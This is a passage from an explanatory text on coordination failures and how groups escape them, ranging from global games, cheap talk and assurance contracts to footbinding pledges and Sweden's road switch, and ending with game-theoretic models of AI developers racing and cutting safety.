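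Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the argument with an example in which two firms decide whether to invest. A firm that stays out gets 0. A firm that invests gets θ if the other invests too and θ − 1 if it doesn't, where θ represents the state of the market. If θ is above 1, investing is better whatever the other firm does, and if θ is below 0, staying out is better. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both firms invest and one in which both stay out. Here p* is 1 − θ, so investing is risk-dominant if θ is above one-half.

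Suppose now that each firm's only information about the market is its own estimate of θ, which has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1. The elimination then goes as follows.

1. A firm whose estimate is below 0 stays out, since it expects a loss even if the other firm invests.
2. A firm with an estimate of 0.1 reckons that the other's estimate is below 0 with a probability of about 24 percent. The other firm would then stay out and investing would cost the first firm 1. On average investing brings in at best 0.1 − 0.24, which is a loss, so this firm stays out as well. The same is true of any estimate up to about 0.15.
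3. Each firm can work out that the other stays out below 0.15. A firm with an estimate of 0.2 then has too high a chance of investing alone, and it too stays out. This step raises the limit to about 0.25, the next raises it to 0.31, the one after to 0.36, and further steps bring it ever closer to 0.5.
4. The same reasoning works downwards from 1. A firm with an estimate above 1 invests regardless, which makes investing safe enough for a firm with an estimate just below 1, and so on down to 0.5.

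The only strategy left is to invest if the estimate is above 0.5 and stay out if it is below. Smaller errors mean more steps but lead to the same threshold. If both firms have an estimate of 0.4 and a typical error of a thousandth, each is practically certain that both would profit by investing together. They still stay out, because each worries about what the other thinks, what the other thinks it thinks, and so on, until the chain reaches a firm whose estimate is below 0. Morris and Shin mention that van Damme connected this effect with Schelling's analysis of surprise attack, where a slight suspicion that the other side might strike can become a reason to strike first.

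Few real managers would follow such a chain to its end, but Morris and Shin point out that they do not have to. When many players face a choice of this kind, the result is the same as if each assumed that any share of the others, from none to all, was equally likely to invest, and chose the better action on that assumption. If six players must all cooperate, this assumption gives each of them only a one-in-six chance that the other five will, well below the two-thirds needed in the running example. The chance is even lower in larger groups, which also did worse in the minimum-effort experiments.

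The argument starts from both extremes, so the firms must think it possible, however unlikely, that the market is so bad that nobody should invest, and also that it is so good that everybody should. If both firms ruled out a θ above 1, the downward steps could not begin.

A greater limitation is that the firms must judge the market mostly from private information. Suppose both also read the same published forecast of θ. Each then knows what the other has read, and if the forecast is accurate enough compared with their own estimates, more than one equilibrium can return. Morris and Shin worked out where this happens. If σ is the typical error of a private estimate and τ that of the forecast, there is a single equilibrium whatever the forecast says only if

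(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

If the public forecast has a typical error of 0.1, private errors must be no larger than about 0.034 to keep the players' expectations of each other from deciding the outcome. If the forecast's error falls to 0.05, private errors must be no larger than about 0.009, roughly a quarter of the earlier limit. Private estimates therefore have to improve much faster than public ones.

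Even when there is only one equilibrium, public news can change people's behavior more than its content justifies, because everyone who hears it knows that others have heard it too. Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's study of television advertising. Advertisers pay more per viewer to reach very large audiences, such as the Super Bowl's, and Chwe found that those who pay this premium sell things people prefer to buy if others do, such as Apple's Macintosh computer or beer. Battery makers gain less from each viewer knowing that millions of others are watching.

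The prediction also becomes less definite outside the simplest games. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to any number of players and actions, as long as each player's reason to take a higher action grows when others do so. A single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but it may depend on the exact distribution of the errors, which an outsider is unlikely to know in a real case.

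### Rare mistakes over many rounds

Another explanation assumes that people reason very little. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), people play a coordination game many times with changing opponents. Each looks at an incomplete sample of what others have done recently, chooses the best reply, and occasionally makes a mistake. If mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time in one equilibrium over the long run. Kandori, Mailath and Rob published a similar model in the same year.

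In a stag hunt, a group tends to settle in the risk-dominant equilibrium. In *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, Bokrantz (2010) applies Young's model to the same matrix used here. If nobody makes mistakes, the group settles on cooperation or defection depending on its early history. If people sometimes make mistakes, it takes fewer of them to move the group from cooperation to defection than to move it back.

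For example, suppose ten players each choose the best reply to what the whole group did in the previous round. Since p* is 2/3, they all cooperate if at least seven cooperated last time, and otherwise they all defect. Suppose also that each player mistakenly does the opposite in one round out of ten, at random. Cooperation breaks down when four or more players make this mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 78 rounds. Defection breaks down only when seven or more do, which happens about once in 110,000 rounds. The group therefore defects more than 99.9 percent of the time, and this share rises as mistakes become rarer.

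However, the model's long-run prediction can take a very long time to come true. In a group of 100, cooperation breaks down only if at least 34 players make mistakes in the same round. With the same error rate, that happens about once in 14 billion rounds, so a group that plays once a day and begins by cooperating will go on cooperating for tens of millions of years. For a large population in which everyone watches everyone else, the long-run prediction is therefore almost no guide to what an observer would see, and early history matters far more.

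Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, made a more basic objection. The models assume that people are equally prone to mistakes in every situation. But these "mistakes" are usually interpreted as experiments, and people who are already getting the best payoff have little reason to experiment, while people stuck in the worse equilibrium might try something new in the hope of escaping. Bergin and Lipman proved that if mistake rates vary by situation, a suitable choice of rates can select any equilibrium that was possible without mistakes, even when mistakes are vanishingly rare.

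Their example has payoffs of 8 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection, with 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Here p* is 3/5, so the standard models select mutual defection. In a large population, cooperation ends if about two-fifths of the players make mistakes, while defection ends if about three-fifths do. If players at or near mutual cooperation make mistakes at a rate of ε to the power a, where ε is the rate elsewhere, the prediction changes to mutual cooperation once a exceeds 3/2. The same reversal occurs in the group of ten. If its members make mistakes once in 100 rounds when cooperating and still once in ten when defecting, cooperation lasts about 500,000 rounds on average and defection about 110,000.

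*Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) defends the original prediction. If players take more care when a mistake would lose them more, they make fewer mistakes in the risk-dominant equilibrium, and the models again predict that equilibrium. In the running matrix, a slip lowers a player's payoff by 2 when everyone defects and by 1 when everyone cooperates, so defectors would be more careful. Defection should therefore last longer if mistakes are slips. If they are instead attempts to find something better, people have more reason to make them when everyone is defecting.

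Small changes to how people learn can also affect the outcome. Bokrantz describes a variant by the economist Sjaak Hurkens in which a player sampling what others have done may draw the same past event several times. One mistake, sampled repeatedly, can then tip the group in either direction, and both equilibria remain possible however rare mistakes become. Young's link with risk dominance also does not generally extend to games with more players or actions.

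These models fit large populations whose members react to what they have seen and don't expect to influence anyone, but they fit a handful of well-informed players much less well. A student who kept the same partner in the minimum-effort game could choose 7 after a bad round to get the partner to choose a higher number. That choice would count as a mistake in an evolutionary model, even if it was deliberate. With only two players, one such choice may be enough to change the equilibrium.

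## How groups move from a worse equilibrium to a better one

A group stays in a coordination failure because each member thinks it too unlikely that enough others will change. In the two-player stag hunt, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the other player's chance of cooperating is above the threshold p*. Reformers can therefore give people more reason to expect cooperation, or change the payoffs so that people need less confidence in each other.

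### Promises before play

The easiest method is for players to tell each other what they intend to do. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested free, non-binding messages in a stag hunt. The safe action paid 800 points whatever the other player did, while the risky action paid 1,000 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise, so p* was 0.8. In the second half of each session, pairs without messages never reached the better equilibrium. Pairs reached it 53 percent of the time when one player could announce an intention and 90 percent when both could, according to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000).

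Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that in many stag hunts an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". In the running matrix, for example, a player who means to defect gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and so makes the same promise as an honest player. The objection does not apply to Cooper and colleagues' game, because a player who chose the safe action got 800 whatever the other player did and had no reason to mislead anyone.

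Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, compared the two kinds of game at the University of Manchester. In the second, a player who chose the safe action got 700 if the other did the same and 900 if the other took the risk, so every player wanted the other to take the risk. Players announced their intentions before each round and faced a new opponent each time. The table gives the share of rounds that ended in the better equilibrium.

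| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action pays the same either way | 2% | 70% |
| Safe action pays more if the other takes the risk | 5.5% | 18.5% |

When both players had promised to take the risk, they did so more than 96 percent of the time in the first game and less than half the time in the second. Talking also did some harm in the second game, raising the share of rounds in which only one player took the risk from 27 to 47 percent. The second game is slightly riskier, with a p* of 0.875, but people played the two games similarly when they could not talk.

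Charness got a different result in Barcelona. In his experiment, one player in each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper, which the other then read. Aumann's objection applied to all three of his stag hunts, yet pairs reached the better equilibrium 86 percent of the time with messages and 16 percent without. In the version where p* was two-thirds, as in the running matrix, senders kept 107 of their 112 promises to cooperate. Charness also ran the second Manchester game with his own method, and 84 percent of pairs coordinated. He could not say for certain why the results differed. In Manchester, both players sent messages at the same time, by computer, and students in the two cities may have expected different things of their partners.

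The order of events also mattered. When senders had to fix their action before writing the message, and everyone knew it, only 38 percent of pairs reached the better equilibrium. The economist Joseph Farrell had suspected this would happen. A sender who has not yet decided can promise to cooperate, expect the partner to believe it, and then do best by keeping the promise, because cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields 3. But if the sender has already chosen to defect, they can only gain from deceiving the partner.

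Charness used a prisoner's dilemma to test whether his students kept promises merely out of honesty. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time, but both players cooperated in only 2 percent of pairs.

Talk can move two people out of mutual defection if they believe each other. Whether they do seems to depend on details that theory leaves out. For larger groups, Charness mentions a 1999 experiment by Roberto Weber and three colleagues, in which groups coordinated better when a larger share of their members spoke simultaneously.

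### Pledges that bind only if others make them

A cooperator who trusts a promise still loses if the other player breaks it. An assurance contract removes that risk by binding each person only if enough others sign. Crowdfunding websites use such contracts when they refund backers of any project that misses its funding target.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the mechanism with a town that must build a dike before a flood. The dike is useless if it is lower than six feet. A resident gets 900 if everyone helps build it, 950 if the others build it without them, and 0 if nobody works on it, but loses 100 if they work on it and the others don't. Each resident does better by staying home, whatever the others do, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

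Suppose the mayor announces that work will begin only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. A volunteer no longer risks losing 100, but can still gain 50 by leaving the work to others. If work will instead begin only if every resident turns up, anyone who stays away gets 0 rather than 950, because the dike is not built. Everyone volunteering is then an equilibrium, but so is nobody volunteering, because one volunteer can't get the work started alone.

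This second equilibrium matters more in a larger town. Suppose the walk to the town hall lowers each resident's payoff by 1. Signing is then worthwhile if the chance that everyone else signs is above one in 900. If residents decide independently, each of the others must be about 47 percent likely to sign in a town of ten, and about 93 percent likely in a town of 100. Although the contract removes nearly all the risk, a large group can still fail because a single refusal is enough.

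Tabarrok's remedy was to pay people who sign a contract that fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) has his simplest example. A project costs $800, and ten people each value it at $100. A promoter offers to carry it out if all ten pay $80 each. If anyone refuses, the promoter collects nothing and gives $5 to each person who signed.

| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
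|---|---|---|
| Sign | gain $20 | gain $5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so the contract has only one equilibrium and the promoter never has to pay the $5. Tabarrok called it a dominant assurance contract because a strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the others do. A promoter with no competitors could charge each person almost $100 and keep nearly $200. Competition would push the price down towards $80.

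However, the promoter has to know how much each person values the project. If one of the ten values it at only $60, that person would lose $20 by completing the contract and so refuses. The project then fails, although it is worth $960 to the group, and the promoter owes the other nine a total of $45. Asking the nine for $89 each would have worked, but the promoter would have needed to know which person to leave out. Tabarrok also worked out a case in which the promoter knows only that people's values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. For a large group, the most profitable contract then needs about half the people to sign and succeeds only about half the time, even if the project costs nothing.

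Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested bonuses that are paid to contributors if a campaign fails. Each campaign gave a group of ten people two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars for a project worth about 600 to the group, and members could see the running total. Without bonuses, campaigns that started slowly failed, usually by a wide margin. A 20 percent bonus on pledges made in the first minute raised the success rate by more than half, and people kept pledging in the second minute, when they could no longer earn a bonus. Extending the bonus to late pledges worked no better and cost more, because people who waited until the last moment sometimes misjudged what the others would do.

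In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok presents this line of work as a challenge to the view that only governments can finance things like dikes. The tests he cites took place in laboratories, where nobody doubts that the experimenter can pay the bonus. A promoter outside the laboratory would have to put up the money and convince people that it is there.

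### The marriage pledges that helped to end footbinding

For centuries most Chinese families bound their daughters' feet from the age of about six to eight, bending the smaller toes under and forcing the sole towards the heel. The practice was extremely painful and crippled women, and perhaps one girl in ten died of it. Mackie (1996) argued in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that families continued because they expected other families to. A family that stopped alone would have left its daughter with no hope of a proper marriage, so even parents who thought footbinding useless felt obliged to continue.

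China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with intimidating penalties, and again in 1847. Both attempts failed, and a century of criticism from liberal scholars had no visible effect either. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise made the first practical, because every family that joined supplied possible husbands for the others' daughters. Members could therefore stop footbinding once the society had enough families to marry among themselves, without first converting the rest of the country.

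Larger societies followed in Shanghai in 1895 and 1897, and one eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919, according to a sociologist's survey that Mackie cites.

Mackie calls the pledge the pivotal innovation, but its effect can't be separated from that of other changes. The societies also publicised footbinding's harms and told people how foreigners saw it, and a new government banned the practice in 1912, midway through its decline in Tinghsien. Another scholar, Greenhalgh, attributed the change to jobs, schools and better transport, which drew women away from the patriarchal family. The speed of the change favours Mackie's account. Jobs and schools usually spread slowly and unevenly, and it is hard to see how they would have cut footbinding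 in a conservative district from 94 percent to zero in twenty years unless families were also reacting to each other.

Mackie also predicted that pledges of the same kind would help to end female genital cutting in Africa. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal had already invented such a pledge without having heard of his article. He later wrote that it had "succeeded unequivocally" in the village of Malicounda and that people in neighbouring villages were devising their own, as he had hoped. A prediction that comes true is better evidence than an explanation after the fact, although Mackie himself reported this success.

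### How far a change spreads once it has begun

Some people will change when hardly anyone else has, and others wait until nearly everyone has. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter called the number of others a person waits for that person's threshold. Once that many others have changed, the person starts to gain more than they lose by changing too.

Suppose 100 people might join a protest, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they join. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still starts alone, but nobody else will join a single protester, so the protest ends with one participant. An observer would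 probably conclude that the first crowd was furious and the second indifferent, even though the average threshold rose only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The final size of any such group depends on F(r), the number of people whose threshold is r or less. When r people are taking part, F(r) people are willing to, so the spread stops when F(r) equals r. In the first crowd, F(r) is r + 1 until everyone has joined. In the second, F(1) is 1, so the spread stops there, but F(2) is 3. An organiser who persuaded one of the people with threshold 2 to start early would bring in the other, then the person with threshold 3, and so on through the whole crowd. The early starter's own threshold would soon be met, so they would have no reason to leave.

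The hundred scholars who might move to a new journal, by contrast, each have a threshold of 60, so nobody follows until 60 have moved. Their average threshold is not much higher than the protesters', but an organiser would have to find 60 early movers instead of one. Knowing the average threshold is therefore of little use without knowing where the gaps between thresholds are. Organisers rarely know that, and people may not know their own thresholds until they have to decide.

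Centola, Becker and colleagues, in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), measured how large a determined minority has to be to change an established convention. They paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm (Annenberg School for Communication, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*). Once a group had settled on a norm, confederates of the experimenters pushed for a different one. Minorities of 17, 19 and 21 percent failed (Atlas of Science, *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*), and minorities of 25 percent or more succeeded.

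A quarter of the group could be enough because participants met one partner at a time and the activists never wavered. Someone who happened to meet several activists in a row could decide that the norm had changed. If the two words paid equally well, a person who could see the whole group would change only after half of it had.

Centola and colleagues expect the critical mass to vary between settings rather than always be 25 percent. Their activists were working for the experimenters and had nothing to lose, whereas the first scholars to leave an established journal would lose a lot. Pollock, in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, points out that participants earned ten cents whenever they matched a partner, while many real reforms depend on people buying something more expensive, such as an electric car. A committed minority can also move a group to a worse equilibrium,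 since nothing in the experiment required the activists' word to be better than the old one.

### A date set by authority

Some changes cannot spread from a minority. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in the 1960s, everyone had to change at the same moment, because a quarter of drivers could not have switched first to persuade the rest.

Sweden had reasons to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Drivers had to change sides at the borders with Norway and Finland, and virtually every car in Sweden had its steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right, according to MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road*. But in a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament approved the switch anyway on 10 May 1963, by which time the number of cars had tripled to 1.5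 million, and scheduled it for 1967. According to Rare Historical Photos, workers put up a second set of traffic signals at every intersection, wrapped them in black plastic, and removed the plastic early on the morning of 3 September.

Every Swede knew the date and knew that the others knew it, so each driver could be nearly certain what everyone else would do. Players in a stag hunt usually lack that certainty. The new rule needed little enforcement from that morning on, because anyone who kept to the left would have driven into oncoming traffic.

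It is less clear how much better the new equilibrium was. The country had to buy more than 1,000 buses and alter 8,000 others, and the big cities lost their trams, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes*. Motor insurance claims fell by 40 percent at first because people drove nervously, but accidents returned to their old level within two years. Popular Science reports that 1,077 people died on Swedish roads in 1967, against 1,313 in 1965, and that deaths later crept up, though not in proportion to the number of cars. After the change, 57 percent of Swedes thought well of it, though they may have found it an improvement or just got used to it.

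A government can move people to a new equilibrium by naming a day, provided that they expect each other to take the announcement seriously. When Sweden switched to driving on the right, drivers could count on each other to obey because disobedience was visible and could be fatal. The Manchu edict against footbinding in 1665 failed because Chinese families had no such assurance, and each could expect that others would probably go on choosing brides with bound feet. By 1908, according to Mackie, leading Chinese opinion had turned against the practice, and the ban of 1912 succeeded in many places.

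### Temporary incentives and gradual growth

A payment can also start the change, and it can be temporary if the new equilibrium holds without it. In the earlier example, a foundation paid 20 scholars to publish in a new journal, which failed because the payments reached too few scholars. An employer, by contrast, can offer a bonus to the whole group.

In the minimum-effort game, an extra unit of effort cost 10 cents and earned 20 cents if all the other players matched it, so it was worthwhile if the chance of that was above one-half. In a group of four, each of the other three therefore had to be about 79 percent likely to match it. If an employer doubles the reward to 40 cents, the chance that all three match it needs to exceed only one in four, so each needs to be only 63 percent likely to do so.

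In *A change would do you good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) ran a game of this type in which participants played employees of a firm. At first the benefits of coordinating were low, and most groups sank to an inefficient level of effort. When they raised the benefits, coordination improved, but large increases worked no better than small ones. When they later reduced the benefits, groups that had reached a higher level of effort mostly stayed there. One would expect this if the groups had two equilibria all along and the increase mattered mainly because it gave everyone an occasion to try again.

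An older result seems to contradict this. When van Huyck, Battalio and Beil made effort free for a few rounds, the gain vanished soon after the cost returned. One likely explanation is that the students had learned nothing about each other. Choosing the maximum takes no trust when effort is free, so it doesn't show that a person will risk it once effort has a cost. If so, an incentive that removes the risk can fail to have a lasting effect, while a bonus that makes effort more rewarding but leaves some risk gives people a chance to show that they will take it.

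Another way to build trust is to start with a few people, since pairs coordinate much better than large groups. Weber found that an experimenter can "grow" a large group that coordinates well by starting with a small one and adding newcomers who know its history.

Adding members gradually helps because it limits how many people each member has to be unsure about. In a group that starts with 12 members, each of the other 11 must be about 94 percent likely to match an extra unit of effort for that effort to be worthwhile. If 11 people already trust each other completely and one newcomer arrives, the only doubt is about the newcomer, and a 50 percent chance is enough. The newcomer has seen the others make the maximum effort every round, and so has good reason to do the same. In practice trust is never complete, and coordination eventually collapsed in many of Weber's groups as they grew.

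Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, studied voluntary contributions to a shared fund that was worth more in a larger group. Groups that grew slowly cooperated more than those that grew fast, and both their old and new members were better off. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let participants leave their groups and merge with others. Large groups with efficient outcomes came to prevail in most of their communities. These grew from small "seed" groups that made the greatest effort and did not panic when someone fell short, and people who had doubted at first changed their minds.

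These experiments suggest that a large group has a good chance of reaching the better equilibrium if it can admit members one at a time and keep out, or wait for, those who are not ready. That doesn't help when the people who have to cooperate are all there from the start, as when Sweden switched to driving on the right and all drivers had to change at once.

### The editors who left *Lingua*

The linguistics journal *Lingua* is a real example of the academic publishing problem discussed earlier. In October 2015 it ranked third among language and linguistics journals on Google Scholar. Its editors wanted the publisher, Elsevier, to make it free to read and to cut the fee for authors from €1,800 to €400, according to University Affairs. Elsevier refused, and all six editors and all 31 members of the editorial board resigned. They founded a new journal, *Glossa*, as Rooryck, the executive editor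 at the time, recounts in *Lingua to Glossa*.

A lone editor who resigned would have lost a prestigious post and changed nothing, since Elsevier could have found a replacement. A joint resignation by 37 people was much easier to arrange than a joint move by thousands of authors. It also gave authors a reason to follow, because the people whose judgement had made *Lingua* worth publishing in were now at *Glossa*. LingOA and the Open Library of Humanities helped to pay the publishing charges, so authors who moved early did not have to find the money themselves. The editors had to wait, because their contracts forbade them to compete with *Lingua* until January (UC San Diego Library, 2015).

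The exit was incomplete, however, because Elsevier kept the name *Lingua*, with its ranking and library subscriptions, and continued the journal under new editors. Authors whose hiring committees relied on the old name still had a reason to submit papers there. The editors had coordinated their own departure, but committees, libraries and other linguists had made no commitment to leave. Other fields did not follow in a cascade either. Editorial boards have been leaving their publishers since at least 1989, according to a list cited by Language Log (2015), yet scholars still face much the same publishing system. If each field has its own authors, committees and journals, reaching critical mass in one field does little to help the next.

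### What a successful move requires

All these methods depend on an arrangement that people want to keep once they have reached it. The promises made by Charness's students quickly collapsed without one. The mayor's contract provides such an arrangement by changing the game, which began as a prisoner's dilemma. Without that change, anyone who could stay at home and still benefit from the dike would be tempted to stay at home, however many people had promised to help.

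People also have to learn what the others are doing early enough to act on it. Backers of a crowdfunding campaign watch the total rise, newcomers to Weber's groups knew how the earlier members had behaved, and a driver can see which side of the road the other cars are on. A secret promise to give up footbinding would have done little to help a family find a son-in-law. Secrecy does the most harm in groups where everyone must cooperate, because each member needs to be almost sure of all the others.

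Early movers usually also need protection, such as a refund, a sponsor, or a rule that nobody moves until everyone does. Somebody has to set this up. Tabarrok's promoter does so for profit and the editors of *Lingua* did it out of conviction, but often no one has both the motive and the means. Protection also won't persuade a member who prefers the old arrangement. That member can block a contract that requires every signature, and without such a requirement, the others must be able to tolerate that member staying outside.

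## AI race models in which racing is the only stable outcome

Swedish drivers stayed on the right after September 1967 because none of them gained by going back. If each AI developer gained by speeding up while its rivals went slowly, developers would have no similarly stable way to go slowly together. Their promises to slow down would then be worth as little as the promises Charness's students made in a prisoner's dilemma. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built several models of AI races that work this way. Most concern a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, and assume that whoever builds it first gains a great deal.

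### A contest in which cutting safety helps a team to win

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a technical report published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

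A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions improves a team's score as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 4, dropping them improves the score only a quarter as much.

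In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n, and one team considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

1. The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
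2. The winner's AI works with probability s whoever wins, so winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, and the better chance of winning is therefore worth ε × se/µ.
3. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. This costs the team ε/n.

Cutting safety pays if se/µ is greater than 1/n, and raising it pays if se/µ is smaller. The two are equal when

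s = µ / (en).

Teams above this level gain by reducing safety and teams below it gain by increasing it, so this is the only equilibrium in which all teams choose the same level. If µ is at least en, they choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1 are both completely safe, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. If one lowers its safety to 0.82, it wins two-thirds of the time and gets 0.54. The other team then does best by lowering its own to 0.70, the first responds with 0.62, and so on until both reach 0.5. Each again wins half the time, but half of all wins now end in disaster, so each team gets only 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues call this descent a ratchet effect.

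Trust would not help these teams, because a team that is certain its rival will take every precaution still gains by lowering its own safety to 0.82.

### More teams and more information

If every team knows every other team's capability and the best team leads the second by Δ, the second team can overtake only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Overtaking would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is therefore better for the second team whenever se exceeds Δ, so the leader has to lower its own safety to Δ/e to stay ahead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. A lead of 1 or more lets it be completely safe.

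Armstrong and colleagues also solved an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 4 | 5 teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

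Risk is lowest in every column when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When capability matters a lot, a team that knows just its own capability takes risks only if that capability is low, and a team with low capability seldom wins. If everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind.

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Lower enmity always helps. Halving the enmity in the first column of the table makes complete safety the equilibrium for two teams that know nobody's capability.

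The finding about information has not held up well. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traced it to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In real races, luck also matters. When the model gave chance a larger role, teams that learned they were far apart competed less, and publishing capabilities often made the race safer. A later version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead counts for more. The 2022 draft also considered races in which losing teams can cause a disaster. This made the race more dangerous, partly because each team could leave some of the work of preventing a disaster to the others.

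In all these versions each team chooses once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states choose in every period between deploying a risky technology and waiting until they understand it better. If the states are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners to gamble on winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it draws level, so a close race is more dangerous. Making a technology safer can also increase the total risk, because a state may then deploy a more powerful version that it would otherwise have left alone.

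### What one company can achieve by slowing down

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed gives a company a better chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It makes AGI more dangerous when there are many companies, but safer when there are few, because they put enough of the extra resources into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few developers.

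In this model, a company can sometimes gain by committing to go slowly. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, and all can end up better off. The companies' choices are therefore strategic complements, but that does not guarantee a second equilibrium. Like the extra hours of the team whose bonus ended, a slowdown would be temporary unless something stopped the company from reversing it.

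Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race among three companies. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe on the way is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down, but by less than the rule requires, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

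Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted how strongly speed affects the chance of winning until the racing companies matched that pace. The comparison between one company's restraint and a rule for all of them is more informative than these figures. The companies race because each bears only part of the danger it creates and each wants the prize for being first. Gan removed these two incentives one at a time, in both orders. On average, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

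### Whether the fear of catastrophe would stop anyone

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Suppose that AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. A company gets 10 if its own AGI works, 0 if a rival's does, and −20 in a catastrophe. On average, winning the race is worth −2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20) and losing it is worth −8 (0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 20). A company that expects a rival to build AGI anyway would therefore rather win.

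Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this argument furthest. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 200 instead of 20, winning is worth −74 and losing −80, so winning is still better by 6. The size of the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison because both players suffer it equally. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions under which players deploy AGI at an expected loss, and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also thinks smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

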